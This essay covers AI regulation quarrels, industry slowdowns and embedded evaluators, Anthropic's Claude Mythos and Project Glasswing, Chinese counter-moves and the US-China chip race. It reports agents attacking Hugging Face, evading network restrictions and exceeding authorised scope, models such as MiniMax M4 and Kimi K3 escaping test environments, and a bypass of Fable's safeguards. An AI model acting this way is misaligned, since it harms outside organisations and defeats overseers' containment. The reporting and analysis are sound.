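In October 2025 David Sacks, an investor and President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of running a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means shaping rules to suit the companies they are supposed to restrain. A large company may welcome expensive rules because it can afford lawyers and safety tests that would bankrupt a small competitor. The quarrel continued after Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for binding rules in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) reports that Sacks compared the proposals to the American offices that license drivers. Amodei replied that Anthropic tried very hard to propose rules that would slow down frontier companies.

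The laws partly support him. Lawfare, a legal affairs site, notes that some provisions of SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply only to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue, though startups dispute that this spares them the burden. Ojha defends Amodei in *Dario's Treebeard Problem* on the grounds that he argued for regulation when OpenAI was clearly ahead and kept doing so after Anthropic took the lead. This is good evidence that he didn't invent the argument to protect a lead, although a company that is behind can also gain from rules that slow the leader.

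Anthropic's critics have a stronger case over a draft bill that the company shared with Congress and that later leaked. According to Calvin, the bill would have overridden significant parts of state law and made it very hard for the federal government to block a dangerous system. Amodei wrote in his November essay that a federal law should mainly set a minimum and leave states free to go further, so a rival who had read both would have reason to question which position Anthropic held.

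China's Global Times saw a different kind of self-interest. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes it accusing Amodei of trying to hold back Chinese AI through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". Amodei openly supports limits on China's access to advanced chips, so this suspicion has a basis in his stated position.

### Slowing down in 2026

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI said on 18 August that it had paused for two weeks some of the training that prepares its latest models for release, and it kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic, whose models had also broken into outside organisations during tests, paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. After another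 agent evaded network restrictions on 20 September, OpenAI announced a wider pause for its most capable models. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

These decisions cost money, but a careless company might have taken them too. An agent that attacks strangers exposes its owner to lawsuits, and customers don't want a model that exceeds its instructions. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November over the attack and other incidents. Suppose 95% of careful companies and 80% of careless ones would pause after such an attack. A rival that initially saw a 50% chance that OpenAI was careful would then raise its estimate to only 54% after seeing the pause.

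Amodei asked for a slowdown that no single accident would force. On 12 September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that AI was advancing much faster because it was helping to build its successors, and that a more capable swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face could do catastrophic damage. He proposed three steps:

- Companies would let independent evaluators work inside them with access like an employee's.
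- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where the law required it.
- Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Altman promised OpenAI would do the same. Musk also supported Amodei, but said research was unlikely to slow and that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public instead. Rivals would then see fewer new products while the laboratories' research continued at the same pace.

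On 15 September, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns. If a company that rejects a general slowdown also delays its models, a delay doesn't help rivals identify which companies want a slowdown.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Grey wanted naval attachés to inspect each other's shipyards in 1909. The evaluators Amodei proposes would do a similar job, but they would work for independent organisations and could publish their findings. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying they could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows its stated practices.

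On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving such access to METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models. A month later, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with Apollo's at OpenAI. METR's terms are taken from CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* and Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. Apollo gives some of its own terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

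| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Six | Six, for four months |
| Access | An office, company hardware and tools roughly like those of Anthropic's own risk teams | Selected models, training data and records of flagged behaviour |
| Talking to employees | Anthropic encourages staff to treat evaluators as colleagues | Apollo must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with anyone not approved in advance |
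| Publishing | Anthropic has no veto but can remove narrow categories of information; METR can object in public | Apollo reports publicly and can explain the limits on its work |

OpenAI's terms fall short of what Altman promised. In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that this kind of work has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but notes that OpenAI linked them to the White House Accord, a voluntary pledge that leading AI companies signed in September, and did not mention Altman's stronger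 promise.

Anthropic also keeps some details of its model design from the evaluators, because they may work for its competitors too. Tirpitz had a similar objection to British attachés. Apollo had warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that such evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies ignore their findings.

An earlier METR investigation, published on 5 November, shows what outsiders can learn from inside a company. Anthropic let METR study internal data and interview its researchers. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's contribution to research probably accounted for most of the acceleration. Someone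 who looked only at released models could have concluded that, apart from one jump, progress had not sped up.

Anthropic was speeding up while its chief executive called for the industry to slow down. However, it had invited the people who reported the acceleration, which a company trying to hide its pace would probably not have done. It also removed METR's analysis of what might limit further acceleration. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), the co-founder Sam McCandlish argued that publishing the causes would give competitors "a roadmap". He may be right, but a rival deciding whether to speed up would want to read the removed analysis most.

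### What the companies had done by December

Anthropic and OpenAI both kept releasing models. *Страх от загуба на контрол*, a report on the Bulgarian news site Actualno, says that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November. Mowshowitz, in *AI #196*, notes that OpenAI released new versions of its Astra and Sol models within two months of shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI also published figures on how well its models over the years had learned to predict text. It asked other companies to do the same and proposed using the figures to measure the pace of progress. Rivals could then compare their figures, though each company would be measuring itself.

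On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. He proposed that the law require 60 to 90 days. Anthropic had also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Congressman Greg Casar, who wants to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, as saying that "blog posts are nice" but laws are better.

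The delay is a better signal than the summer pauses because Anthropic didn't announce it in response to a single accident. But it is small compared with the acceleration METR found. Even if Anthropic lost six weeks of progress in a year, the other 46 weeks at double speed would equal 92 weeks at the old pace. Investors did not seem to expect the delay to hurt Anthropic much either. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic's shares, which had begun trading that month, rose about 8% early on the day of the announcement. Other companies, such as OpenAI and Meta, also have to take Anthropic's word for when the training would otherwise have begun, though METR's staff inside Anthropic might be able to find out.

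## Claude Mythos, Project Glasswing and the Chinese response

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that it thought too dangerous to release to the public. The model could find hidden flaws in software, and ways to exploit them, better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic shared it only with chosen organisations, to find and fix weaknesses in important software. None of the partners it named was Chinese. By the end of June a Chinese security company was calling Mythos a "cyber nuclear weapon" and offering a rival.

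### The terms of access

Anthropic's announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), gives a defensive reason for the programme. Anthropic expected other developers to have similar models soon, perhaps including some who would not handle them safely, and wanted defenders to fix the most important software first. It named eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It offered up to $100 million of free use and promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned.

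Anthropic said Mythos had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. For many of the flaws not yet repaired, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a short code that is computed from a document but doesn't reveal its contents. When Anthropic later releases the document, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that the text hasn't changed since April. The hashes get around the trade-off between transparency and security, but they prove only that Anthropic knew about those flaws, not that nobody is keeping others for an attack.

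Repairs are better evidence of a defensive purpose. A repaired flaw is useless to every attacker, including American spies, so a programme meant for espionage would have a reason to leave flaws unrepaired. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) reported that the company's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and announced that the programme would expand to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. But it said that the partners were finding flaws faster than anyone could check, report and repair them. Until a flaw is repaired, anyone who knows about it can exploit it.

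Other parts of the April announcement would have given Chinese officials reason to worry even if they believed every word of it. Anthropic listed China first among the states that sponsor cyberattacks. It said that the United States and its allies "must maintain a decisive lead in AI technology", and that it was discussing the model's "offensive and defensive cyber capabilities" with American officials.

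### Who is safer when flaws are easier to find

According to Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing*, Mythos is good at finding flaws because it is good at understanding and changing complex software in general. Defenders and attackers both have to find a flaw before they can repair or exploit it, so an outsider who saw only the search could not tell whether it was for defense or attack.

Kevin Xu, who writes about technology in the United States and China, argues in the transcript of ChinaTalk's podcast *China's Mythos Moment* that a model as capable as Mythos is equally good at exploiting software flaws and repairing them. That is reassuring to anyone who has the model, but whether it should reassure everyone else depends on whose software its holders choose to repair.

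Suppose a Chinese bank's network contains 100 serious hidden flaws, 70 in software that the whole world uses and 30 in Chinese products. Project Glasswing leads to the repair of 60 of the 70 and none of the 30. An ordinary hacker can find 10% of the remaining flaws, and an attacker with Mythos can find 80%. (All these numbers are invented.)

| | Flaws left | Found by an ordinary hacker | Found by an attacker with Mythos |
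|---|---|---|---|
| Before Mythos | 100 | 10 | No such attacker yet |
| After Project Glasswing's repairs | 40 | 4 | 32 |
| After a similar Chinese tool leads to 30 more repairs | 10 | 1 | 8 |

On these numbers, Project Glasswing protects the bank from ordinary criminals, even though the bank is not a member. But the bank is now more exposed to anyone who has Mythos than it was to any attacker before. A Chinese tool would remove most of that exposure without attacking anybody. But it could also search American software for flaws, so it would look like a weapon to the US government.

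In October Anthropic began letting security professionals apply for three levels of access to its most capable models. This was probably little help to Chinese companies, since Anthropic refuses to sell to companies based in China.

### Chinese commentators in April

The first Chinese reactions were fairly calm. ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*, a collection of translated commentary, describes the mood in the Chinese technology press as slightly grudging respect. Claude is popular with Chinese programmers, although Anthropic does not officially offer it in China and some people there call it "anti-China AI" because of Amodei's views. Few commentators openly doubted what Anthropic said Mythos could do.

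A pseudonymous writer for the technology outlet GeekPark defended the decision to withhold the model. The writer argued that people would repair their software only if Anthropic disclosed the threat, but that giving everyone access to the model could set off a catastrophe. The writer added that nobody yet knew whether this judgment was correct.

Founder Park, a sister outlet for entrepreneurs, was more cynical. It joked that "collecting protection money makes money too", and imagined Amodei deciding whom to protect first by how much they paid and how well their values matched Anthropic's. The popular account Cyber Zen Heart thought Anthropic was sincerely cautious and also wanted to charge more. It took the price of Mythos as a sign that AI could become more expensive as it became more capable.

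The commentators ChinaTalk translated suspected Anthropic of wanting money, as many of its American critics do, and did not treat Mythos as an American weapon. But Founder Park saw a danger for companies that were behind, which could no longer study the best models once developers stopped selling them. That would give a Chinese developer a reason to build faster even if it had no interest in hacking. ChinaTalk chose whom to translate, though, and none of the commentators spoke for the Chinese government.

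### The export order of 12 June

By June Anthropic had a newer version, Mythos 5, and a less powerful related model, Fable 5, which it sold to the public with safeguards against misuse. On 12 June the American government ordered it to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched both models off for everyone.

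Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter did not explain the security concern in any detail. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, which was essentially to ask the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic said this had revealed only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. The company had a product to defend, so it may have played down the danger. But if its account is right, American officials were alarmed by the kind of request a defender would make. Chinese officials would find it even harder to tell an innocent use of Mythos from a hostile one, since they cannot question the company or test the model.

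Kıbrıs Manşet's *Çin, yapay zeka tabanlı "siber nükleer silahı" olduğunu iddia etti* (2026), a Turkish-language report drawing on The Independent, says Mythos 5 later became available again to about 100 trusted organisations, including American government agencies. In April a private company had decided who could use Mythos, but the June order showed that Washington could overrule the company, which made the programme look much more like a state's capability than a company's.

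### 360 and the nuclear comparison

On 24 June Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese company 360 Security Technology, presented two tools at a conference in Beijing. Tulongfeng searches for software flaws, and Yitianzhen automates defence. Zhou called Tulongfeng China's version of Mythos. According to 360, it had found 3,432 flaws, of which the Chinese authorities had confirmed 105, about 3%. Reuters, whose report the Straits Times published as *China’s 360 says it has developed tools to match Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026), could not verify the claims. The other 97% may be false alarms or real flaws that nobody has checked yet. Anthropic's partners also had trouble checking everything they found.

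Zhou admitted that Chinese models were still 20% to 30% less capable than the best American ones, but said 360 made up for this by combining models with security expertise, databases of known flaws and automated tools. His claim is plausible, since Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that researchers can already find many of the same flaws without Mythos. It also reports that the security company Aisle claimed its own system had beaten Mythos in several tests, though Aisle, like 360, has a commercial interest in such claims.

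Zhou gave two reasons why China needed such a tool. The first was what he called "one-way transparency". According to *Mutually assured disruption?* (Shen, 2026), he said that American organisations could use Mythos to search for flaws in Chinese systems, while the Chinese could not even glimpse the model. He considered Project Glasswing an astute move by the United States and said that being left out put China at a strategic disadvantage. The example of the invented bank shows why this complaint is reasonable.

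His second reason was that a Chinese equivalent would be a "reciprocal strategic deterrence capability", like the nuclear weapons that keep nuclear states from attacking each other. This is less convincing, because a state can display a missile without losing it, but if it reveals which software flaw it plans to exploit, its rival will fix the flaw and the threat will be gone. The state can still make a general threat, but its rival would have to take it on trust, much as Reuters had to take 360's figures.

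A country can also protect its own software without threatening anyone else's, but Zhou described such AI as a national asset that could both defend infrastructure and give an advantage in attack.

Zhou cited the June export order as proof that Washington wanted a monopoly and called Fable 5 the "civilian, neutered version of Mythos", according to The Decoder's *Chinese cybersecurity firm builds AI tools to rival Mythos*. He belongs to China's top political advisory body, but he was also launching a product, and customers would want a Chinese alternative more if Mythos frightened them. James Griffiths, a consultant formerly of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, told The Independent that China was making a power play to warn the United States not to use Mythos against it.

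Some Western writers assume of China what Zhou assumes of the United States. A July ChinaTalk article, also called *China's Mythos Moment*, imagines a Chinese programme modelled on Project Glasswing. Ministries and state companies use a powerful new model to check their own systems, while the Ministry of State Security uses it to look for flaws it can exploit abroad. The article presents this fictional scenario as a plausible future. Each side finds it easy to imagine the other's spies misusing a defensive programme, much as the British officer thought a railway was defensive if Britain built it and offensive if Russia did.

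### Use by American agencies

Whether Zhou's fear was justified depends partly on what American intelligence agencies were doing with Mythos, and little about that is public. None of the eleven named launch partners was a military or intelligence body, but the April announcement did not name the other 40 or more organisations. Kıbrıs Manşet does not say which government agencies regained access after the June order. It quotes Griffiths as citing American reports that the National Security Agency's systems, and even the most highly classified networks, could easily be broken into. If he meant that Mythos could do this, someone had probably tested it on the agency's own networks, which would be a defensive use.

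None of this shows that an American agency used Mythos to attack anyone, but an intelligence agency would keep such an attack secret, so the lack of proof is not good evidence that none did. Anthropic had quarrelled with the Department of War, so it was not simply an arm of the American government. But in June it had obeyed an order it disagreed with, and a cautious Chinese official would assume it might have to do so again.

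### The minister's article

Stan (2026) reported in *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* that by August Chinese officials were privately worried that the United States could turn Mythos into an offensive weapon. On 13 September China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, discussed Mythos publicly in an article listing six risks from AI, published in *China Cyberspace*, the journal of the country's internet regulator. Chen named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs that AI was making it much easier to find flaws and write malicious software, according to *China's spy chief names two US AI models as a cyber threat* (Stan, 2026).

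Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, notes that Chen did not accuse anyone of using either model against China. Chen also did not mention China's own cyber operations, which Western researchers have often described and Beijing routinely denies. Days earlier, Anthropic had reported that a Chinese-speaking group had used Claude to find several unknown flaws in a major security product. It identified two of the group's operators as students at a university in Hunan. So at least some people in China could use Anthropic's models despite the restrictions, though nothing suggests they had Mythos.

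Chen had published warnings like this before Mythos existed. Jiang (2025), in *Security minister warns of growing cyberthreats*, describes a September 2025 article in which Chen accused certain countries of suppressing China's cyber technology industry. Liu, in *From AI to to data leaks, cyber dangers threaten China's infrastructure*, reports an earlier article about AI and threats to infrastructure. MLex's *China intelligence chief flags AI warfare as key front in tech rivalry* (2026) reports that Chen also wrote about military AI in the Communist Party's main theory journal on 15 April 2026. That was eight days after Anthropic announced Mythos, but he may have written most of it earlier. Unlike these pieces, his later September warning singled out two American products. This shows that Mythos worried the head of China's main intelligence service, but not that China was building anything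 because of it.

### The search for a Chinese equivalent

In June 2026, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months. Jie Tang, who co-founded the Chinese developer Z.ai, told Elon Musk the same month that China would have one before the end of the year. The American think tank IAPS expected China to have one in February 2027, according to ChinaTalk.

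Z.ai claimed that its GLM-5.2 model was already as good as Mythos at finding flaws, at about a sixth of the cost. NDTV's *China's New AI Cybersecurity Tool On Par With Anthropic's Mythos* cites security researchers who agreed that the model matched Mythos at finding flaws but said it trailed the leading American models in many other areas. Those other areas matter for hacking. Xu points out that AI was already quite good at finding bugs before Mythos, and that the new ability was to carry out a long, multi-step project without help, which a serious attack requires.

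The Chinese company MiniMax claimed something closer to this on 3 December, when it released its M4 model. Mediasat's *MiniMax Unveils M4 AI Model Built for Huawei Chips, Not Nvidia* (2026) reports MiniMax's claim that during development M4 found many serious, previously unknown flaws, escaped from its test environment and attacked the company's own systems. MiniMax reduced some of these abilities in the public version and planned to offer a separate "Cyber" edition only to approved security research institutions, much as Anthropic had done with Mythos. Nobody outside the company had confirmed the account, and alarming claims can also help promote a model. MiniMax's shares rose by as much as 48% the next day, though the report attributes the rise to testers' early reviews.

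MiniMax admitted that M4 was well behind the best foreign models. Qian writes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that evaluations over the previous year had consistently put Chinese models behind American ones. As of early December 2026, Chinese companies claimed that their models had some of Mythos's abilities, but no Chinese equivalent had been independently confirmed.

### Was any of this a counter-build?

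Several of the Chinese projects that looked like answers to Mythos were already under way.

| Chinese step | Had it begun before Mythos? | How far Mythos explains it |
|---|---|---|
| 360's tools, June | Probably in part. 360 presented them only eleven weeks after the announcement. | Zhou named Mythos as the reason, but the announcement was also marketing. |
| Z.ai's GLM-5.2, June | Probably. It is a general model in an existing series. | Mostly as a standard of comparison in the company's claims. |
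| Alibaba's Qwen4-Max, November, and MiniMax's M4, December | Both belong to existing series, though much of the work may have come after April. | Ordinary competition explains the models. Mythos may have influenced how the companies restricted them. |
| Draft ban on exporting AI tools for cyberattacks, October | No sign of it | Possibly a good deal, along with incidents involving Chinese models. |

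Of the Chinese companies, only 360 gave Mythos as its reason for building. But nobody outside 360 knows when it started the work, so Mythos may have changed the product's name and sales pitch more than the product itself. The other companies wanted models that were good at writing software, as Anthropic did. If Mythos became good at finding flaws because it was good at software, Chinese models would probably have gained the same ability even without the announcement of Mythos.

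Mythos gave Zhou a strong argument for building, much as Reagan's missile shield gave one to Soviet weapons designers. It may also have led China to restrict its own models more tightly. In October the Ministry of Commerce proposed a ban on exporting AI tools that could attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that recent models from Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot were weaker at attack and better at defence. China had its own reasons to be careful. Researchers at the security company CrowdStrike had found hackers using a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 had broken out of a British government test.

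Alibaba tried to separate defence from attack during training. ABC Color's *Alibaba presenta su nuevo modelo de IA, Qwen4-Max* (2026) reports that the company removed training data useful for attacks and kept data for finding and fixing flaws. If this worked, the model would be the closest AI equivalent of Jervis's fixed guns, which protect their owner and threaten nobody. But Alibaba's own experts judged the result, and finding flaws is also the first step in an attack. Alibaba also withheld the model's weights, the internal settings users need to run it on their own computers. This stops hackers from altering the model but makes it harder for outsiders to check what it can do.

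The Chinese draft would ban exporting these tools but not owning them. Ding and Anderson quote an analyst who thinks Beijing increasingly regards such abilities as "strategic assets". Zhou interpreted the American order on Fable 5 the same way. If the ban takes effect, China could keep its most capable models at home and call this a safety measure, and American officials would have as little ability to check that claim as Chinese officials had with Mythos.

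## The American and Chinese build-up of AI chips and models

The quarrel over Mythos is part of a larger build-up of AI chips, data centres and models by the United States and China. Both governments give defensive reasons for it. The United States also tries to limit how many advanced chips China can get, whereas Britain in 1909 only tried to find out how much nickel Germany was buying.

### Why Washington wants a lead

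On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. It said China was using such technology to modernise its armed forces, including its weapons of mass destruction, and to commit human rights abuses. Three weeks earlier Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had given a broader reason. He said that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough, and that in technologies as basic as advanced chips the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". That aim would call for keeping the chips from civilian users, such as medical researchers, as well as from the Chinese army and police.

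The Trump administration went further in its July 2025 AI Action Plan, titled *Winning the Race*. In the opening statement, Trump called "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative. The plan also proposed research on understanding and controlling AI systems, and tests of whether the best models could help someone make weapons.

People who connect dominance with safety usually reason that powerful AI is coming regardless, and that the first country to get it may dictate to the others. They want that country to be a democracy, and they argue that a democracy with a comfortable lead could slow down when a model looked dangerous. Anthropic's Dario Amodei made a version of this case in January 2025, arguing that if export controls kept China from getting millions of chips, the United States and its allies might for a time be the only ones with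 the best models, and could perhaps turn this into a lasting lead.

A Chinese official could accept that all of this was sincere and still be alarmed. A lasting lead in AI might give its holder a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the ability to impose its will on every rival and keep that position. When Grey said in 1909 that the British fleet threatened nobody, he could point to Britain's small army. The United States has no comparable weakness that would limit what it could do with better AI.

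### Why Beijing wants its own

China's State Council set the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030 in a plan of July 2017, five years before the American chip controls. The controls then gave China a defensive reason for much of the same programme. At a Politburo meeting in April 2025, Xi Jinping called for self-reliance in AI, including chips and basic software. The defensive reason is credible because the United States had already cut China off, but it explains only why China wants to make its own chips, not what it would do with them. China's defence white paper of 2019 predicted that AI would change how wars are fought. The Pentagon signed a contract worth up to $200 million with OpenAI in June 2025, and similar ones with Anthropic, Google and xAI in July. Neither country's civilian AI industry is clearly separate from its armed forces, which is why Vaynman and Volpe expected AI to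 fall in their "dead zone".

In October 2023, a day after the United States tightened its chip export controls, China announced a Global AI Governance Initiative that opposed technological monopolies and the disruption of supply chains. In July 2026 Xi objected to placing one country's security above that of others. His complaint resembles Herz's description of the security dilemma, and Taiwan could equally make it about China's own build-up.

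Beijing also cites open models as evidence of good intentions. Developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba have published the weights of many of their models, so anyone can run and examine them, and Chinese leaders describe this as sharing AI with poorer countries. Publishing weights would work against a state that wanted a monopoly. But a company that is behind has commercial reasons to give models away, since it gains users and outside programmers, and a state could publish its second-best models while keeping the best. Alibaba has already withheld the weights of Qwen4-Max.

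### Controls and counter-moves

The 2022 controls applied to chips that exceeded limits on both computing performance and the speed of data exchange with other chips. Nvidia, the leading American designer, soon offered China the A800 and H800, which kept most of the performance but had slower connections. Navies had responded similarly to the Washington treaty, building cruisers just under its 10,000-ton limit. In October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped the connection-speed test, which brought both chips under the controls, and Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20.

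| Date | Step | How far it answers the rival | What else explains it |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | American controls on chips and chipmaking equipment | Almost entirely. They cost American companies sales. | Little |
| May 2024 | China's third state chip fund, 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) | The controls probably made it larger and more urgent. | China had set up similar funds in 2014 and 2019. |
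| November 2024 | A US congressional commission asks for a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to acquire AGI | The commission presented it as a race with China. | Congress created the commission to report on China's effects on American security. |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek releases its R1 model | The controls gave it a reason to economise on chips. | It was competing with OpenAI and with other Chinese developers. |
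| January 2025 | OpenAI and partners announce Stargate, up to $500 billion of American data centres | They promoted it partly as a way to keep America ahead. | OpenAI needed the computing power, and had planned the project before R1 came out. |
| November 2025 | Trump's Genesis Mission, which applies AI to research at national laboratories | His order described a race and invoked the Manhattan Project. | It was also a science and energy programme. |
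| November 2026 | American controls on chips going to data centres in third countries | They were meant to stop Chinese companies renting the chips. | A scandal at Nvidia had made the loophole embarrassing. |

China would have built a chip industry without the controls, as the 2014 fund shows. But before 2022 its AI companies could buy from Nvidia, and few of them wanted slower chips from the Chinese company Huawei. The controls brought Huawei new customers who had no other supplier. So China probably built AI chips sooner than it otherwise would have, which makes this part of its chip industry a counter-build. The controls also kept the most precise chipmaking machines out of Chinese factories, so they may have made China more determined to build its own chips while delaying its success.

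DeepSeek is a weaker example of a response to Washington, although Americans reacted to it as one. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, ran a hedge fund that had bought about 10,000 Nvidia chips before the controls. DeepSeek reported that it trained V3, the model underlying R1, on 2,048 H800s, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the controls, and that the final training run cost about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. On 27 January 2025 Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value, and Trump called DeepSeek a wake-up call for American industry. Some commentators concluded that the controls had failed. Amodei concluded that they should be tighter, and Liang had said in 2024 that his company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, never money. The commission had recommended a national project two months before R1 was released, so the American calls for one cannot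 have been a reaction to it.

Selling chips to China did not reassure it either. In July 2025 the Trump administration allowed sales of the H20 to resume after a three-month ban. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said on television that the idea was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. Chinese regulators then summoned Nvidia to explain whether the chip had hidden controls, and discouraged companies from buying it. China could also retaliate outside AI, because it dominates the supply of rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. By the time Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the United States had eased its controls on some chips, including Nvidia's H200, and China had suspended its controls on rare earths until November, according to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*.

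The H200 was still the most advanced chip that China could buy in November 2026. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, as saying that Chinese companies had placed few orders because they were trying to build their own chips, and that he thought they were probably many years behind. If he is right about both, Chinese buyers were turning down better chips than they could get at home. Their motive looks more political than commercial, though some may have been renting better American chips in other countries.

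The latest controls targeted those rentals. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that from 19 November exporters needed licences to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, unless the buyer was headquartered in the United States. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. It isn't clear how long American policy will hold, since Trump suggested the same week that China might get Nvidia's better Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced.

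### Whether it is one race

Many American analysts treat the competition as a single race to AGI. RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of expert papers, predicts that the race will intensify as the wider rivalry does. But in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, finds little evidence that the Chinese government is racing towards AGI or superintelligence, and thinks American talk of a race could help start one.

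China's official targets support him. In August 2025 the State Council published its "AI Plus" plan, which set adoption targets for AI devices and agents of more than 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. These targets are for using AI in factories, hospitals and offices, and a country could meet them without having the world's best model. That month, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and the researcher Selina Xu wrote in the New York Times that American companies had become too absorbed in building superhuman AI while China concentrated on putting existing AI to work.

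Chinese companies are more ambitious than the plan. DeepSeek describes AGI as its goal, and Alibaba's chief executive has said that his company's goal is superintelligence. In February 2025, Alibaba promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan on computing and AI over three years. The government could also redirect chips from factories and hospitals to one large training run. American officials therefore have some reason for concern. But the doubts about a single race still matter, because if China is mostly pursuing economic growth, an American crash programme would be the thing most likely to persuade its leaders that they need one too.

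### Building now or waiting

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022), a preliminary paper, models a race between two states for a technology that would give the winner a strategic advantage but could also cause a disaster for both. Each state has one of three levels of knowledge and may move up a level, by chance, in each round. It then decides whether to build or wait. If it builds, it can choose the most powerful version it is capable of or a weaker version that it understands better. The more powerful version is more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster. At the highest level of knowledge, a state can build without any danger. Waiting gives a state more chances to learn to build safely, but its rival may win in the meantime.

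How much a state will risk depends on what it would lose if its rival won, which is called enmity in the model. Under the model's assumptions, losing the race is always less bad than a disaster. The table compares two levels of enmity, using a simplified version of the model and invented figures. A disaster is a loss of 100, winning is a loss of 0, and losing to the rival is a loss of either 30 or 60. If the state neither wins nor causes a disaster, the rival wins.

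| The state's position | If it builds now | If it waits | Expected loss when losing costs 30 | Expected loss when losing costs 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far behind | Wins 5%, disaster 10% | Wins 2% | Build 36, wait 29 | Build 61, wait 59 |
| Close behind | Wins 30%, disaster 10% | Wins 20% | Build 28, wait 24 | Build 46, wait 48 |
| Level | Wins 50%, disaster 2% | Wins 40% | Build 16, wait 18 | Build 31, wait 36 |

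A state that is far behind waits at either level of hostility, because cutting corners would hardly improve its chances. A state that is close behind waits if the harm from losing is 30, but if the harm is 60, it builds and accepts a 10% chance of disaster. Once it catches up, it builds in both cases, but by then it knows how to build with only a 2% chance of disaster. Catching up therefore makes the race more dangerous between mild rivals and less dangerous between bitter ones. Stafford and colleagues reach the same result in the full model, where the leader may also take more risks to finish before a reckless rival causes a disaster.

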